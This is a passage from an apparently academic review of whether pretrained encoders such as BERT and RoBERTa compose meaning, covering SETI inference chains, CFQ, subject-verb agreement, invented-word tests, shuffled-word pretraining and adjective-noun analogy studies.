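Fodor and colleagues then fine-tuned SentBERT on the ratings. When they trained it on a random sample of all pairs, its correlation on the remaining pairs rose to between 0.8 and 0.85. When they trained it only on the ordinary pairs and tested it on the others, its correlation rose from 0.17 to about 0.4. The encoder can learn how rearrangement changes meaning, but it learns little about this from ordinary pairs. Training on them also puts little pressure on the model to learn this, because averaging word vectors already gives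 a correlation of 0.8 on those pairs. The main dispute about tests with held-out combinations is whether one should expect a model to generalise from such data.

### SETI's chains of two inferences

Fu and Frank built *SETI* (2023) to test this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They combined two basic inferences. The first depends on a verb. If someone realises that a man is eating a pizza, then a man is eating a pizza, but this doesn't follow if someone hopes that he is. They used 15 verbs like "realise", which linguists call veridical, and 15 like "hope". The second inference changes the sentence itself, by replacing a word or by turning an active sentence into a passive one. For example, replacing "boy" with "kid" gives a valid inference, while replacing "woman" with "man" gives an invalid one.

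Chaining the two gives four kinds of item. The conclusion follows only if both steps hold.

| Premise | Conclusion | Verb step | Sentence step | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He realises a boy is jumping into the water | A kid is jumping into the water | Holds | Holds | Yes |
| He realises a woman is smiling | A man is smiling | Holds | Fails | No |
| He hopes a boy is jumping into the water | A kid is jumping into the water | Fails | Holds | No |
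| He hopes a woman is smiling | A man is smiling | Fails | Fails | No |

Fu and Frank fine-tuned six models, including the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on three tasks that differ in what the training data contain:

- In Task 1, the models train on the two basic inferences separately and take the test on chains. In the hard version, the test uses new sentences with familiar word replacements. For example, a model that has learned "boy" to "kid" from a sentence about jumping into water meets it again in one about playing in the mud.
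- In Task 2, they train on some chains and take the test on others. The easy version trains on "realise" with word replacements and "hope" with passives, then exchanges the partners. The hard version trains only on chains in which both steps hold or both fail, and tests the two mixed kinds.
- In Task 3, they train on one basic inference alone and on chains that contain the other. The easy version trains on passives alone and on "realise" with word replacements, then tests "realise" with passives. One hard version tests "hope" with a valid replacement and another tests "realise" with an invalid one, after chains in which both steps held.

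As a check, the researchers also split the same data at random. Most models then scored close to 100%, and all scored above 80% even in the hard versions of Tasks 1 and 2. The models can therefore solve items of this kind.

With held-out combinations, ALBERT and RoBERTa nearly solved both versions of Task 1, and the models did about as well on the easy versions of Tasks 2 and 3 as they did on random splits. On the hard version of Task 2, all six models fell to 50% in each of the five runs. On the hard versions of Task 3, the models scored 100% on "hope" with a valid replacement but did badly on "realise" with an invalid one.

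### Where the 50% comes from

On a question with two possible answers, 50% looks like guessing. In the hard version of Task 2, it is also exactly the score of a model that has learned a simple, consistent rule. The training data contain only two kinds of chain:

$$(\text{holds}, \text{holds}) \to \text{yes}, \qquad (\text{fails}, \text{fails}) \to \text{no}.$$

In the training data, the verb step and the sentence step always agree, so a model can get every item right by using only one of them. Four rules fit this data perfectly. They give different answers only on the kinds of chain in the test, where the correct answer is always "no".

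| Rule | "Realise" with an invalid step | "Hope" with a valid step | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps must hold (intended) | No | No | 100% |
| Only the verb matters | Yes | No | 50% |
| Only the sentence step matters | No | Yes | 50% |
| Either step is enough | Yes | Yes | 0% |

The scores hold if the two kinds of test item are equally common. Nothing in the training data favours the intended rule over the others, and a one-cue rule is simpler to learn. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of item would show which cue a model used, since a model with a one-cue rule would get all of one kind right and all of the other wrong.

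The verb is the more likely cue, because it is one of only 30 words. Relying on the verb would also explain Task 3. "Hope" occurs there only with the answer "no", so a model that relies on the verb gets every test item with "hope" right. Fu and Frank also attribute the 100% to this shortcut. In the other hard version, "realise" occurs only with "yes" in training and the correct test answer is "no", so the same model would get every item wrong. Fu and Frank report falls of 40 to 100 percentage points when models lack the relevant rule, and the largest fall was presumably in this version.

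Task 1's training data are more informative than Task 2's, although the task looks harder because those data contain no chains. "Someone hopes that a man is eating a pizza, so a man is eating a pizza" is in effect a chain whose second step is trivially valid, since the sentence does not change. Likewise, a plain replacement of "woman" with "man" is a chain whose verb step is trivially valid. Seen this way, Task 1's training data cover every case except the one in which both steps fail. A model only has to learn that a bad verb or a bad replacement is enough for "no", and can then add up the evidence. ALBERT's and RoBERTa's success therefore shows that they can use both cues at once in a new kind of sentence, which is a modest form of systematicity.

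### Recovery after a few examples

Fu and Frank next gave the models a few examples of the missing kinds of chain. Most models improved sharply after four examples in Task 1, two in Task 2 and one in Task 3, the same as the number of missing kinds in each task. BERT needed more. Fu and Frank conclude that the models quickly acquire the missing knowledge. The table of rules may explain this, since a single "realise" chain with an invalid step rules out two of the four candidates, and a single "hope" chain with a valid step rules out one more.

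But the models may have recovered in Tasks 2 and 3 simply by becoming more likely to answer "no", which is the correct answer to every test item and every added example. A model that answered "no" to everything would score 100%. Ruling this out would require chains with the answer "yes". Task 1 includes them, so its results are stronger evidence that a few examples teach the models how to combine the steps.

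### Is a held-out split fair?

When the training data leave the rule open, a model's failure may be due more to the data than to the model. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) proposed a formal way to check whether the data settle the rule. They represent a task as a tree of functions in which each function takes the results of the ones below it. They imagine a learner that knows the shape of the tree, sees the correct value at every point in it during training, and memorises each function as a table of inputs and outputs. A training set is fair if this learner gets the whole task right, which requires the set to include every possible input to every function.

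Their example uses eight short formulas about truth and falsity. Four are enough for training:

$$T \Rightarrow F, \qquad T \Rightarrow \neg F, \qquad F \Rightarrow \neg T, \qquad F \Rightarrow T.$$

Once the negations are evaluated, the training examples cover all four pairs of truth values for the arrow ("if ... then") and both inputs for the negation sign. The training data therefore contains all the information the learner needs to evaluate the other four, such as $T \Rightarrow \neg T$, which it has never seen.

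By this standard, the hard version of Task 2 is unfair, because its training data contain only two of the four possible inputs to the function that combines the two steps. The easy version's training data contain all four. But a model can fail a fair test. Geiger and colleagues built provably fair inference tasks from sentences with quantifiers and negation, and standard networks failed them. Only networks designed to compare the two sentences part by part did well, and even they made mistakes. Geiger and colleagues did not test BERT or any other pretrained encoder.

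The definition is also strict enough to exclude some generalisations that people make. It assumes a learner that keeps a separate list of words for each position, so a name seen only as an object is unknown to it as a subject. "Ann loves John" would be an unfair test if Ann appeared in the training sentences only as the object of "loves". Yet Hadley's child at the zoo makes this kind of generalisation from one or two sentences about otters. A split that is fair in this sense can test weak systematicity but not strong systematicity.

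A further argument for the hard *SETI* tasks is that a pretrained encoder has already seen the words in pretraining, so it does not learn English from the fine-tuning data. No English speaker who understood the question would conclude that a man is smiling from the fact that someone realises a woman is. If pretraining had taught the models this, it might have steered them towards the intended rule. The result is evidence that pretraining did not steer them strongly enough, but not that they lack the knowledge, because they learn what the labels mean only from the examples, which fit "answer by the verb" just as well as the intended rule.

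Fine-tuning a model on general inference data first can make the meaning of the labels clear. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021), the study that *SETI* builds on, trained BERT on MultiNLI together with the basic inferences. This seemed to help on chains built entirely from templates. On more natural sentences, BERT still failed on chains in which both steps held and the answer was "yes". That failure is harder to excuse than the 50%, because even a model that relied on one cue would have answered these correctly.

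### Turning questions into queries

In inference tests the model answers only yes or no, whereas in CFQ it must write a complete database query for each question. For "Did M0 direct M1", where M0 and M1 stand for names, the query counts matching entries in a film database. CFQ's developers generated the questions from rules and recorded which rules they used for each one. This let them make three splits, each with 95,743 training and 11,968 test questions, in which the two sets have about the same mix of words and rules but combine them differently.

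An encoder cannot generate a query on its own, so researchers attach a decoder. *Learning to Compose Representations of Different Encoder Layers towards Improving Compositional Generalization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares several systems by the share of their queries that are exactly right.

| System | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without pretraining | 34.9 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 17.9 |
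| T5 with 11 billion parameters | 61.4 | 30.1 | 31.2 | 40.9 |
| RoBERTa with a new decoder | 60.6 | 33.6 | 36.0 | 43.4 |
| RoBERTa with recombined layers | 72.8 | 53.2 | 52.2 | 59.4 |
| HPD, a specialised system without pretraining | 72.0 | 66.1 | 63.9 | 67.3 |

Pretraining more than doubles the average score, from 17.9% to 43.4%. Model size adds little, since RoBERTa-base scores slightly higher than a T5 model nearly a hundred times its size. But HPD, which builds its queries in a way that suits CFQ, beats both without pretraining. RoBERTa's score varies by 27 points between splits built by the same method, so a result on one split is a poor guide to results on the others.

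Lin and colleagues raised RoBERTa's average by 16 points without changing what it had learned in pretraining. A decoder normally receives only the vectors from the encoder's last layer. They suspected that different kinds of information, such as word meaning and sentence structure, are tangled together there. In their version, each decoder layer can draw on every stage of the encoder. An encoder with $M$ layers has $2M$ stages, because each layer first applies attention and then a feed-forward network. If $H_i$ is the set of vectors after stage $i$, decoder layer $l$ receives

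$$K_l = \sum_{i=1}^{2M} w_{l,i}\, H_i,$$

and training sets the weights $w_{l,i}$. The decoder uses a second sum of the same form, with its own weights, for the values in its attention.

Part of RoBERTa's low score thus came from the read-out. The same was true in tests of noun compounds, where the usual method of reading the last four layers hid most of what BERT could do. The same change also helped a Transformer trained from scratch on CoGnition, a test of translation from English to Chinese, where it cut the error rate on new phrases from 28.4% to 20.4%. Recombining the layers may therefore help mainly by giving the decoder more information. Even with this change, the gap remains, and about four queries in ten are still wrong.

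COGS (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is another widely used test of generalisation in interpreting sentences. According to Fodor and colleagues, work on COGS and on SCAN, a test with simple commands, shows that standard Transformers learn the tasks fairly easily from a representative range of examples but fail to generalise beyond that range. Their own sentence encoders likewise failed to generalise when they had to judge swapped sentences after training only on ordinary ones.

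## Checking whether combinations were memorised in pretraining

*SETI* and CFQ exclude certain combinations from the fine-tuning data, but those combinations may have appeared in the encoder's pretraining text. A correct answer on such a combination therefore has three possible explanations.

### Storage, analogy and composition

Suppose a model correctly answers that a counterfeit watch is still a watch. It may have stored the answer, because its pretraining text often mentions counterfeit watches and describes them as watches. It may have reasoned by analogy with stored phrases such as "counterfeit purse" and "fake watch". Or it may have composed the answer from the meanings of the two words, since "counterfeit" changes who made the watch but not whether it tells the time.

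Analogy can look like composition because it also works for new phrases. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* treats the two as competing explanations, because analogy uses information about other phrases, while the principle of compositionality allows only the meanings of the parts and their structure. Memorisation, analogy and composition predict different results as a combination becomes rarer.

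| Explanation | Frequent combination | Rare combination | Combination never met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Correct | Less reliable the rarer it is | Guessing |
| Analogy | Correct | Correct if similar stored combinations have the same answer | The same, with errors where similar combinations mislead |
| Composition | Correct | Correct if the model has learned both words | Correct if the model has learned both words |

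Most tests use frequent combinations, which cannot distinguish memorisation from composition. Rare combinations can be misleading because they often contain rare words, and even a model that can compose will fail if it has not learned what those words mean. A model may also do both. People store common phrases even when they could work out the meaning, so a model that handles frequent phrases better than rare ones may still be able to compose.

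### Subject-verb pairs that BERT never met

Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, trained BERT from scratch so that they could count exactly which words appeared together in its training text. They used only English Wikipedia (2.3 billion tokens) because the books in BERT's original training text are no longer public.

Their test was subject-verb agreement. In "The section ___ nothing", the model succeeds if it gives "adds" a higher probability than "add". This is grammar, not meaning, but it has a rule that applies to every pair of words:

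$$\text{number}(\text{subject}) = \text{number}(\text{verb}).$$

Wei and colleagues used 23,298 natural sentences from Wikipedia and a much larger set of grammatical nonsense sentences. The nonsense sentences combine 200 nouns, 336 verbs and 56 sentence frames, in the singular and the plural, which gives $2 \times 200 \times 336 \times 56 = 7{,}526{,}400$ items. Natural sentences often contain other clues to the verb's number, such as "two" or another plural verb, but in the nonsense sentences the subject is the only clue. They then separated the subject–verb pairs that had appeared together in at least one training sentence from those that never had. The table gives error rates in percent.

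| Method | Natural, pair met | Natural, pair never met | Nonsense, pair met | Nonsense, pair never met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more common verb form | 39.1 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Choose the more common subject-verb pair | 22.9 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| BERT | 3.3 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 17.6 |

A lookup table of pairs would have to guess on any pair it had not stored, so BERT's error rates of 8.8% and 17.6% on unseen pairs rule out pure memorisation. BERT does somewhat worse on unseen pairs than on seen ones, but memorised pairs may not explain this gap. Unseen pairs probably contain rarer words, and verb frequency alone has a large effect. On the nonsense sentences, BERT's error rate was 2.2% when the correct verb form was at least 16 times as common as the other form, and 62.5%, worse than guessing, when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common.

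To test whether frequency causes the errors, Wei and colleagues removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs from the training text, put back a fixed number, and trained a new BERT for each setting. When the singular and plural forms were equally common, with between 1 and 10,000 examples of each, the error rate fell steadily as the number of examples rose. When they kept one form at 100 or 1,000 examples and varied the other, errors on a form rose as the other form became more common.

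They then used probes to locate the two kinds of error. One probe predicted from BERT's vector at the blank whether the sentence needed a singular or plural verb, and the other predicted a verb's number from its own vector. For rare verbs, the second probe often failed too, and the probes' combined error was close to BERT's error on the task. BERT had apparently not learned whether these verb forms were singular or plural, which seems to take between 10 and 100 examples. When the rival form was more common, the second probe still identified the verb's number correctly, but BERT chose the wrong form.

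Such a mistake does not require the rule to be missing. A model that fills in blanks has good reason to favour common words. If $c$ is the rest of the sentence, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{combats} \mid c)}{P(\text{combat} \mid c)} = \frac{P(c \mid \text{combats})}{P(c \mid \text{combat})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{combats})}{P(\text{combat})}.$$

"Combat" is 102 times as common as "combats" in the training text, partly because it is also a noun. If the model weighted the two forms by these raw counts, it would still choose "combat" when the sentence favoured the singular by 50 to 1. A model that applied the rule but was slightly unsure of the subject's number would therefore make this kind of error. Wei and colleagues leave open whether BERT lacks the rule in these cases or has it and overrides it.

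They conclude that BERT mostly behaves like a learner that has the rule but sometimes misjudges the words. Their design compares a rule with a lookup table but does not test for analogy. If BERT processes "sheepdog" much as it processes "dog", it can choose the right verb for a noun-verb pair that was not in its training data by relying on the most similar words that were.

### Replacing every word in the sentence

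The nonsense sentences of Wei and colleagues keep the original words around the subject and verb. In *Does BERT really agree?*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) replaced words throughout the sentence with others of the same grammatical category. For example, their nonsense sentence "The gift in the origins reflects" has the same structure as "The plate near the glasses breaks". They compared BERT's accuracy on 10,000 nonsense sentences for each structure with its accuracy on meaningful sentences that other researchers had written for this purpose, and on sentences of the same pattern from BERT's Wikipedia training text. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

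BERT did almost as well on nonsense as on meaningful sentences when no other noun stood between the subject and the verb. When a noun that differed in number from the subject came between them, such as "origins", accuracy on nonsense fell close to chance, although BERT handled the meaningful versions well. It often did better still on the Wikipedia sentences, which fits the idea that stored word sequences help. BERT also did badly on sentences like "The boy knows the girls play", where a reader may at first take "the girls" as the object of "knows". Adding "that" after the first verb solved the problem.

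When words in the Wikipedia sentences were replaced one at a time, changing the subject had little effect, but changing the verb or a word just before it could lower accuracy a great deal. In "The cat that chases the mice runs", the words next to "runs" belong to a separate clause and should not affect its number. The influence of neighbouring words may explain why BERT got over 82% of Wei and colleagues' nonsense sentences right, since those sentences left the neighbouring words in place.

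The near-chance scores may exaggerate BERT's weakness. Lasri and colleagues give one nonsense example for each of nine structures, and in "The bombings that the tune picks flows" they mark "flows" as correct, although the subject is plural. Another example has a singular noun with a plural verb inside its relative clause. These may be misprints, but if the program that generated the sentences often made such mistakes, even a perfect model would lose accuracy. Lasri and colleagues also did not test people, who might struggle with nonsense sentences too.

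### Words and vectors that did not exist before

Testing with an invented word avoids the need to search the training text. Kim and Smolensky (2021), in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, adapted an experiment on infants. Someone who hears "I saw a blick" can tell that "blick" is a noun and then say "The blick jumped". To give BERT-large a new word, they used vocabulary entries that BERT's developers had left unused, so no text had influenced their vectors.

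In each run, Kim and Smolensky introduced two new words to BERT in one sentence each, such as "A ___ needs two people" for a noun and "She ___ at the group" for a verb. They trained only the vectors of these two words and froze the rest of the model. They then masked words in new sentences and checked whether BERT gave the new noun a higher probability than the new verb where a noun belonged, and the reverse where a verb belonged. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

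| Pair of categories | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Noun and verb | 88.1% |
| Verb and adjective | 87.3% |
| Noun and adjective | 83.1% |
| Verb and adverb | 78.7% |
| Adjective and adverb | 71.2% |
| Noun and adverb | 67.3% |

Since the network was frozen, it must already have been able to treat a new vector as a noun or a verb. Memorisation cannot explain the result, because no sentence with these words existed. The result resembles Hadley's example of the child who hears "otter" as an object and then uses it as a subject. But the child needs only one or two sentences, while BERT needed about 51 passes over the same two sentences, with a learning rate of 5 (fine-tuning RoBERTa usually takes a rate of around 0.00002). Kim and Smolensky also chose when to stop training by accuracy on 200 further test sentences, which a child would not have.

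They acknowledge that analogy could produce the same result. Training may have moved the new noun's vector close to that of one real noun, so BERT treated it as a copy of that word. They propose checking whether a whole region of vectors works equally well, which would be better evidence that BERT has a general category of nouns.

Goodale and Mascarenhas sampled from such a region instead of training a vector. They fitted a generative model to BERT's input vectors for nouns and drew new vectors from it. In 3,000 draws for BERT-large, the closest match to any real word's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.7, so the new vectors were not copies. When they tried entirely random vectors, the differences between adjective classes disappeared. This suggests that a network can process an invented word sensibly only if the word's vector resembles those of real words.

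With the sampled nouns, BERT's vector for "skilled" still changed more from noun to noun than its vector for "French". BERT could not have memorised these pairs, because they were new. The invented noun's vector made the probes' predictions worse for every class of adjective, but in BERT-base it lowered the cosine by only 0.012 for adjectives like "skilled", compared with 0.039 for adjectives like "French". The drop was therefore smallest where the invented noun should, in theory, matter most, so the result is at best a weak trace of the expected pattern. The probes were trained only on real nouns, so they may have handled invented vectors worse than BERT did.

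### Test words that were not really new

COGS, the test of sentence interpretation, controls how often and in which roles certain words appear in training. For example, "hedgehog" appears in the training set only once, as part of a subject, and the model must later interpret a sentence in which a hedgehog is the object. This is a demanding test for a network trained only on COGS, but a pretrained model has already been trained on many sentences with "hedgehog" as the object.

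*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) checked how much this matters by replacing such words with ones that did not occur in pretraining. The scores of pretrained models fell sharply, while those of models without pretraining did not. This repeated the result of an earlier experiment on T5, a pretrained encoder-decoder model. With real words, T5 interpreted 83% of the COGS generalisation items correctly. With invented strings such as "bahufowu", which a search had shown to be absent from T5's pretraining text, it scored 64% to 69%. When each test word was a new vocabulary entry with its own new vector, the best score was 32%.

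A control set suggests that the fall with invented strings was not a failure to compose. The set uses the invented words in new sentences but in the same positions as in training. T5's accuracy on this set fell from 97% to between 70% and 78%, and its accuracy on words in new positions fell from 96% to between 74% and 80%. T5 was thus less accurate with the invented words in both cases, and putting them in new positions did not lower accuracy further. Pretraining had inflated the score on the original words by making them familiar.

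With completely new vectors, T5 scored 79% on the control set but only 37% on words in new positions, so here it did fail to carry a word over to a new use. A smaller T5 scored 28% with pretraining and 75% without it. This is probably because, as with the random vectors of Goodale and Mascarenhas, a pretrained network has learned to process only inputs that resemble real words. The same model can therefore look fairly systematic or not systematic at all, depending on how the tester makes a word new. A learner that applied a rule to any noun would be less sensitive to this choice.

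Familiarity also matters more in some parts of COGS than in others, and it helps most with new uses of single words. In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts compare an easy COGS task with a hard one on which current models make no progress, and argue that the difference lies in the tasks themselves.

### Pretraining on scrambled sentences

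A tester can also disrupt all the combinations in the pretraining text instead of checking them individually. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia with the words of each sentence in random order. A model trained this way learns which words occur together but has little chance to learn how order affects meaning. For other versions, they shuffled groups of two, three or four words, which kept many short phrases intact. As controls, they trained one model on words drawn at random according to their frequency and another on normal text but without position vectors.

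Sinha and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on ordinary text. They also tested the models on subject-verb agreement without fine-tuning, using Wikipedia sentences with a noun between subject and verb, and sentences constructed for the test. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Pretraining | PAWS | MultiNLI | Agreement, Wikipedia | Agreement, constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 94.5 | 86.1 | 91.2 | 88.1 |
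| Groups of four words shuffled | 94.3 | 83.8 | 66.9 | 70.7 |
| Single words shuffled | 89.7 | 82.6 | 59.0 | 70.7 |
| Random words | 58.6 | 71.9 | 65.4 | 50.1 |
| Normal order, no position vectors | 57.2 | 63.4 | Not tested | Not tested |

The model pretrained on shuffled words scored on average only 3.3 points below the normal one on the fine-tuned tasks. Even on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share nearly all their words, it lost less than five points. It could not have learned much about word order in pretraining, so it must have learned what PAWS requires from the labelled pairs. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning data as well, accuracy on PAWS dropped noticeably. DIIN's high PAWS scores are also consistent with this explanation, since it had no pretraining beyond fixed word vectors.

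The agreement tests gave the opposite result. Without fine-tuning to make up for the missing word order, accuracy on the Wikipedia sentences fell from 91.2% to 59.0% (guessing gives 50%). On a third agreement set, made of nonsense sentences, there was almost no difference in accuracy, but the normal model scored only 68.7% and results varied widely between training runs.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa's success on common benchmarks comes largely from statistics about which words occur together. Their experiment shows what the benchmarks require, but it is less informative about how ordinary RoBERTa solves them, because a model that can combine words in order may do so even when word content would be enough. Still, the result means that a high score on these benchmarks, including PAWS, is not evidence that pretraining taught a model to compose. *Word Order and World Knowledge*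 (2024) tested the same kinds of model on word analogies and found only slight differences between natural and shuffled order.

### What survives shuffling

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that the shuffled text still contained information about order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into subwords. The pieces of a word like "flightless" therefore stayed together in the right order, so the model could learn from them that neighbouring positions belong together.

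Some neighbouring words also stay together by accident. If a sentence of $n$ words is put in a completely random order, any one of its $n-1$ original pairs survives with probability $1/n$, so the expected number of surviving pairs is

$$\frac{n-1}{n},$$

or nearly one per sentence. In short sentences, that is a large share. Sinha and colleagues also required every word to move. A three-word sentence ABC can then become only BCA or CAB, and each of these keeps one original pair.

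Ravishankar and colleagues trained small models to test these explanations. When they shuffled subwords instead of words, the position vectors kept some structure, but less. They attribute what remained to a correlation between words and sentence length, since some words are more common in short sentences. When they replaced every subword with a random one, the structure disappeared.

They also trained classifiers on the full-sized models' vectors to predict which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 training examples, the classifiers were 80.4% accurate for normal RoBERTa, 71.8% for the shuffled version and 50.2% for the one without position vectors. This is weaker evidence than it seems that word order information survives shuffling, because the test sentences were in normal order and a model with position vectors receives each word's position as input. The classifier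 may have read that position from the vectors, which requires no knowledge of English word order.

Their results on harder tasks are more informative. Some of these tasks require working out who did what. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", "he" could refer to either man, and the reader has to use their roles to decide.

| Task | Normal order | Words shuffled | No position vectors |
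|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas (pronouns, as with Sid and Mark) | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| WinoGrande (a larger, filtered set of the same kind) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
| ReCoRD (reading comprehension, F1 score) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |

On the Winograd schemas, the shuffled model did no better than one without access to word order, even after fine-tuning on normal sentences. Across the six tasks with larger gaps, it trailed the normal model by 8.1 points on average. Normal pretraining must therefore teach RoBERTa something about word order that fine-tuning on these tasks cannot replace. RoBERTa learns more than which words occur together, but these results do not show whether it stores phrases or composes them.

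The shuffled models may also have partly undone the shuffling. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a pretrained language model to guess the order of a sentence from its words alone. Shuffling the input lowered scores on nearly all the tasks tested, but most of the loss disappeared when the language model first restored a likely order. Sinha and colleagues object that this recovers only the most likely order, while syntax concerns the actual one. For "The onion chopped the chef", the likely order is "The chef chopped the onion", so a model that works from likely orders would fail on the sentences that separate composition from word content.

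### Adjective-noun pairs absent from the training text

The most direct evidence on analogy comes from adjective-noun pairs that nobody is likely to have met. Ross and colleagues combined 102 nouns with 12 adjectives, six like "fake" and six like "homemade" or "useful", and kept the 798 combinations that made sense. Of these, 180 never occur in C4, a very large collection of web text, including "counterfeit scarf" and "fake reef". Twelve people answered a question about each pair, such as "Is a counterfeit scarf still a scarf?", on a five-point scale. Their answers often agreed, even on the pairs absent from C4.

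The models were Llama 2, Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen 2, all text generators with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, a short story made the answer clear. For instance, a fake crowd of paid actors is more of a crowd than one made of painted dummies. The best models did about as well as people, and nearly all did as well on unseen pairs as on frequent ones. With only 28 pairs, six of them unseen, the experiment could easily miss a moderate difference.

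Without a story, there is often no single correct answer, so Ross and colleagues compared each model's rating with the range of human ratings. Most models again did as well on unseen pairs as on frequent ones. But the range was wide for adjectives like "fake", and a rule that ignored the noun did better than every model except Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. The rule answered "unsure" for every pair with such an adjective and "definitely yes" for every other pair. A stricter test compared the model's probabilities for all five answers with the spread of human answers, and it separated the models from the rule more clearly. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.17 for the largest Llama 3 and 0.40 for the rule.

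If a word pair is absent from a model's pretraining data, memorisation cannot explain the model's good answers about it. Searching C4 cannot fully confirm that a pair is absent, because C4 is only a stand-in for the undisclosed training text of these models, and an exact search for "counterfeit scarf" would miss "counterfeit scarves".

### Why analogy is not enough

The 2025 follow-up by the same researchers, *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, builds a model that can only use analogy. The model stores the human ratings of the 279 most frequent pairs. For a new pair, it finds up to five stored pairs with similar words and predicts its rating from theirs. The researchers measured similarity using GloVe vectors, Llama 3 vectors or the WordNet hierarchy, and the choice made little difference.

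On the unseen pairs, the analogy model's best divergence from human ratings was 0.25, compared with 0.17 for the largest Llama 3. It did worst where a noun breaks the adjective's usual pattern. Homemade cookies are cookies and homemade furniture is furniture, but homemade money is not really money, because money has to come from an issuing authority. The model's divergence for "homemade money" was 0.81. The analogy model also made different errors from Llama 3 and explained only 12% of the variation in Llama 3's errors.

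The small store of examples may partly explain this, as it has only one pair with "knockoff" and none with "unimportant", while people have met far more phrases. The researchers therefore also asked 143 people to answer by analogy with any phrase that came to mind. These participants found an analogy in 56.4% of cases, most often by keeping the adjective and changing the noun. In those cases, their ratings were usually close to those of people who had answered freely (average divergence 0.16). But for "homemade money" and "homemade currency", analogy led many people to answer "yes", unlike those who had answered freely. Ratings shifted further when an analogy was harder to find.

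This is reasonable but limited evidence that people do not rely on analogy alone. The researchers deliberately chose nouns for "homemade" that were likely to break the pattern, and with at most 12 ratings per pair, none of the individual shifts was statistically significant. Asking for one conscious analogy is also a poor imitation of a mind or network that draws on thousands of stored phrases at once. The researchers conclude that analogy works for a large part of the data and that composition seems necessary for the rest. They say only that Llama 3 might be composing.

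None of the models in the 2024 study is an encoder, and a 70-billion-parameter generator has more than 600 times as many parameters as BERT-base, but the same method would suit encoders. A tester could fine-tune BERT on human ratings of the frequent pairs, test it on pairs that do not occur in Wikipedia, and use the analogy model and the rule that ignores the noun as baselines. Pairs that break an adjective's usual pattern, such as "homemade money", would be the most informative, because a model that relied on the adjective or on similar phrases would get them wrong.

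## Training an encoder to compose

If masked-word pretraining leaves an encoder with little ability to compose phrases, further training might add it. Researchers have tried both fine-tuning on tasks that seem to need composition and changing the encoder itself.

### Fine-tuning on swapped sentences and on sentiment

In 2021, Yu and Ettinger fine-tuned the five models from their phrase tests and ran the same tests again. They fine-tuned one version of each model on the Quora part of PAWS and another on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The two sentences in each of the Quora part's 11,988 training pairs share nearly all their words, so word content should help little. The treebank contains 215,154 phrases of many lengths from film reviews, which people sorted into five grades of sentiment. Phrases inside a longer phrase have their own labels, so a model has to learn how a word like "not" changes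 the sentiment of what follows.

PAWS training did not help. The models learned the task, reaching accuracies between 80% and 91%, but their correlations with human ratings on the AB-BA pairs fell slightly at many layers. Correlations rose mostly in XLNet and XLM-RoBERTa, usually where they had been negative. On paraphrase pairs that share exactly half their words, RoBERTa's best accuracy rose by about two points but stayed close to chance.

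Yu and Ettinger attribute this partly to the swap-distance shortcut in PAWS. They also found that training on PAWS barely changed BERT's phrase vectors, which they take as further evidence that the task is easy to solve without better representing what phrases mean. The input format may matter too. BERT reads both sentences of a pair together, so training can improve how it compares them without changing the vector it gives a phrase on its own.

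Sentiment training changed the vectors much more. BERT's best correlation on the AB-BA pairs rose from about 0.2 to about 0.39, and nearly all its read-outs improved. XLNet and XLM-RoBERTa also gained. RoBERTa got worse on these pairs with every read-out, whichever task it was trained on. On the full BiRD set, however, it improved more than any other model. Yu and Ettinger suggest that fine-tuning helped RoBERTa keep word content through its layers but may have damaged its representation of word combinations.

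A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation in the human scores, up from 4%. With 410 pairs, its 95% interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.47, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the result. But it is the highest of about 65 combinations of layer and read-out, and it comes from a sudden peak in the CLS vector at layer 4. The classifiers trained on paraphrases showed no comparable gain. Fine-tuning BERT on sentiment and then using its last layer, as most people do, would give little of the benefit.

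### Why phrase length might matter

To find out where the peak came from, Yu and Ettinger fine-tuned BERT again on subsets of the sentiment data, each containing phrases of a single length from two to six words. The layer-4 peak appeared with every subset but was always lower than with the full dataset. It was highest for two-word phrases, the length used in the test, and lowest for six-word phrases. Yu and Ettinger suggest that phrases close to the test length help most directly, and that a mixture of lengths teaches the model to pay closer attention to how phrases are built.

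The subsets have between 9,935 and 15,050 phrases, and the largest, with four-word phrases, did not give the strongest peak, so size does not explain the differences among them. Size could explain the advantage of the full dataset, which is more than ten times as large as any subset. Fine-tuning on 11,000 phrases of mixed length would separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

It is also unclear why sentiment labels help with "law school" and "school law", since neither phrase is positive or negative. After sentiment training, BERT's CLS vector stayed close to its pretrained version until the fifth layer and then changed rapidly. Yu and Ettinger think the peak may combine information kept from pretraining with a new sensitivity to phrases, but they did not test this. They predict that labels that capture more of a phrase's meaning than just its sentiment would work better.

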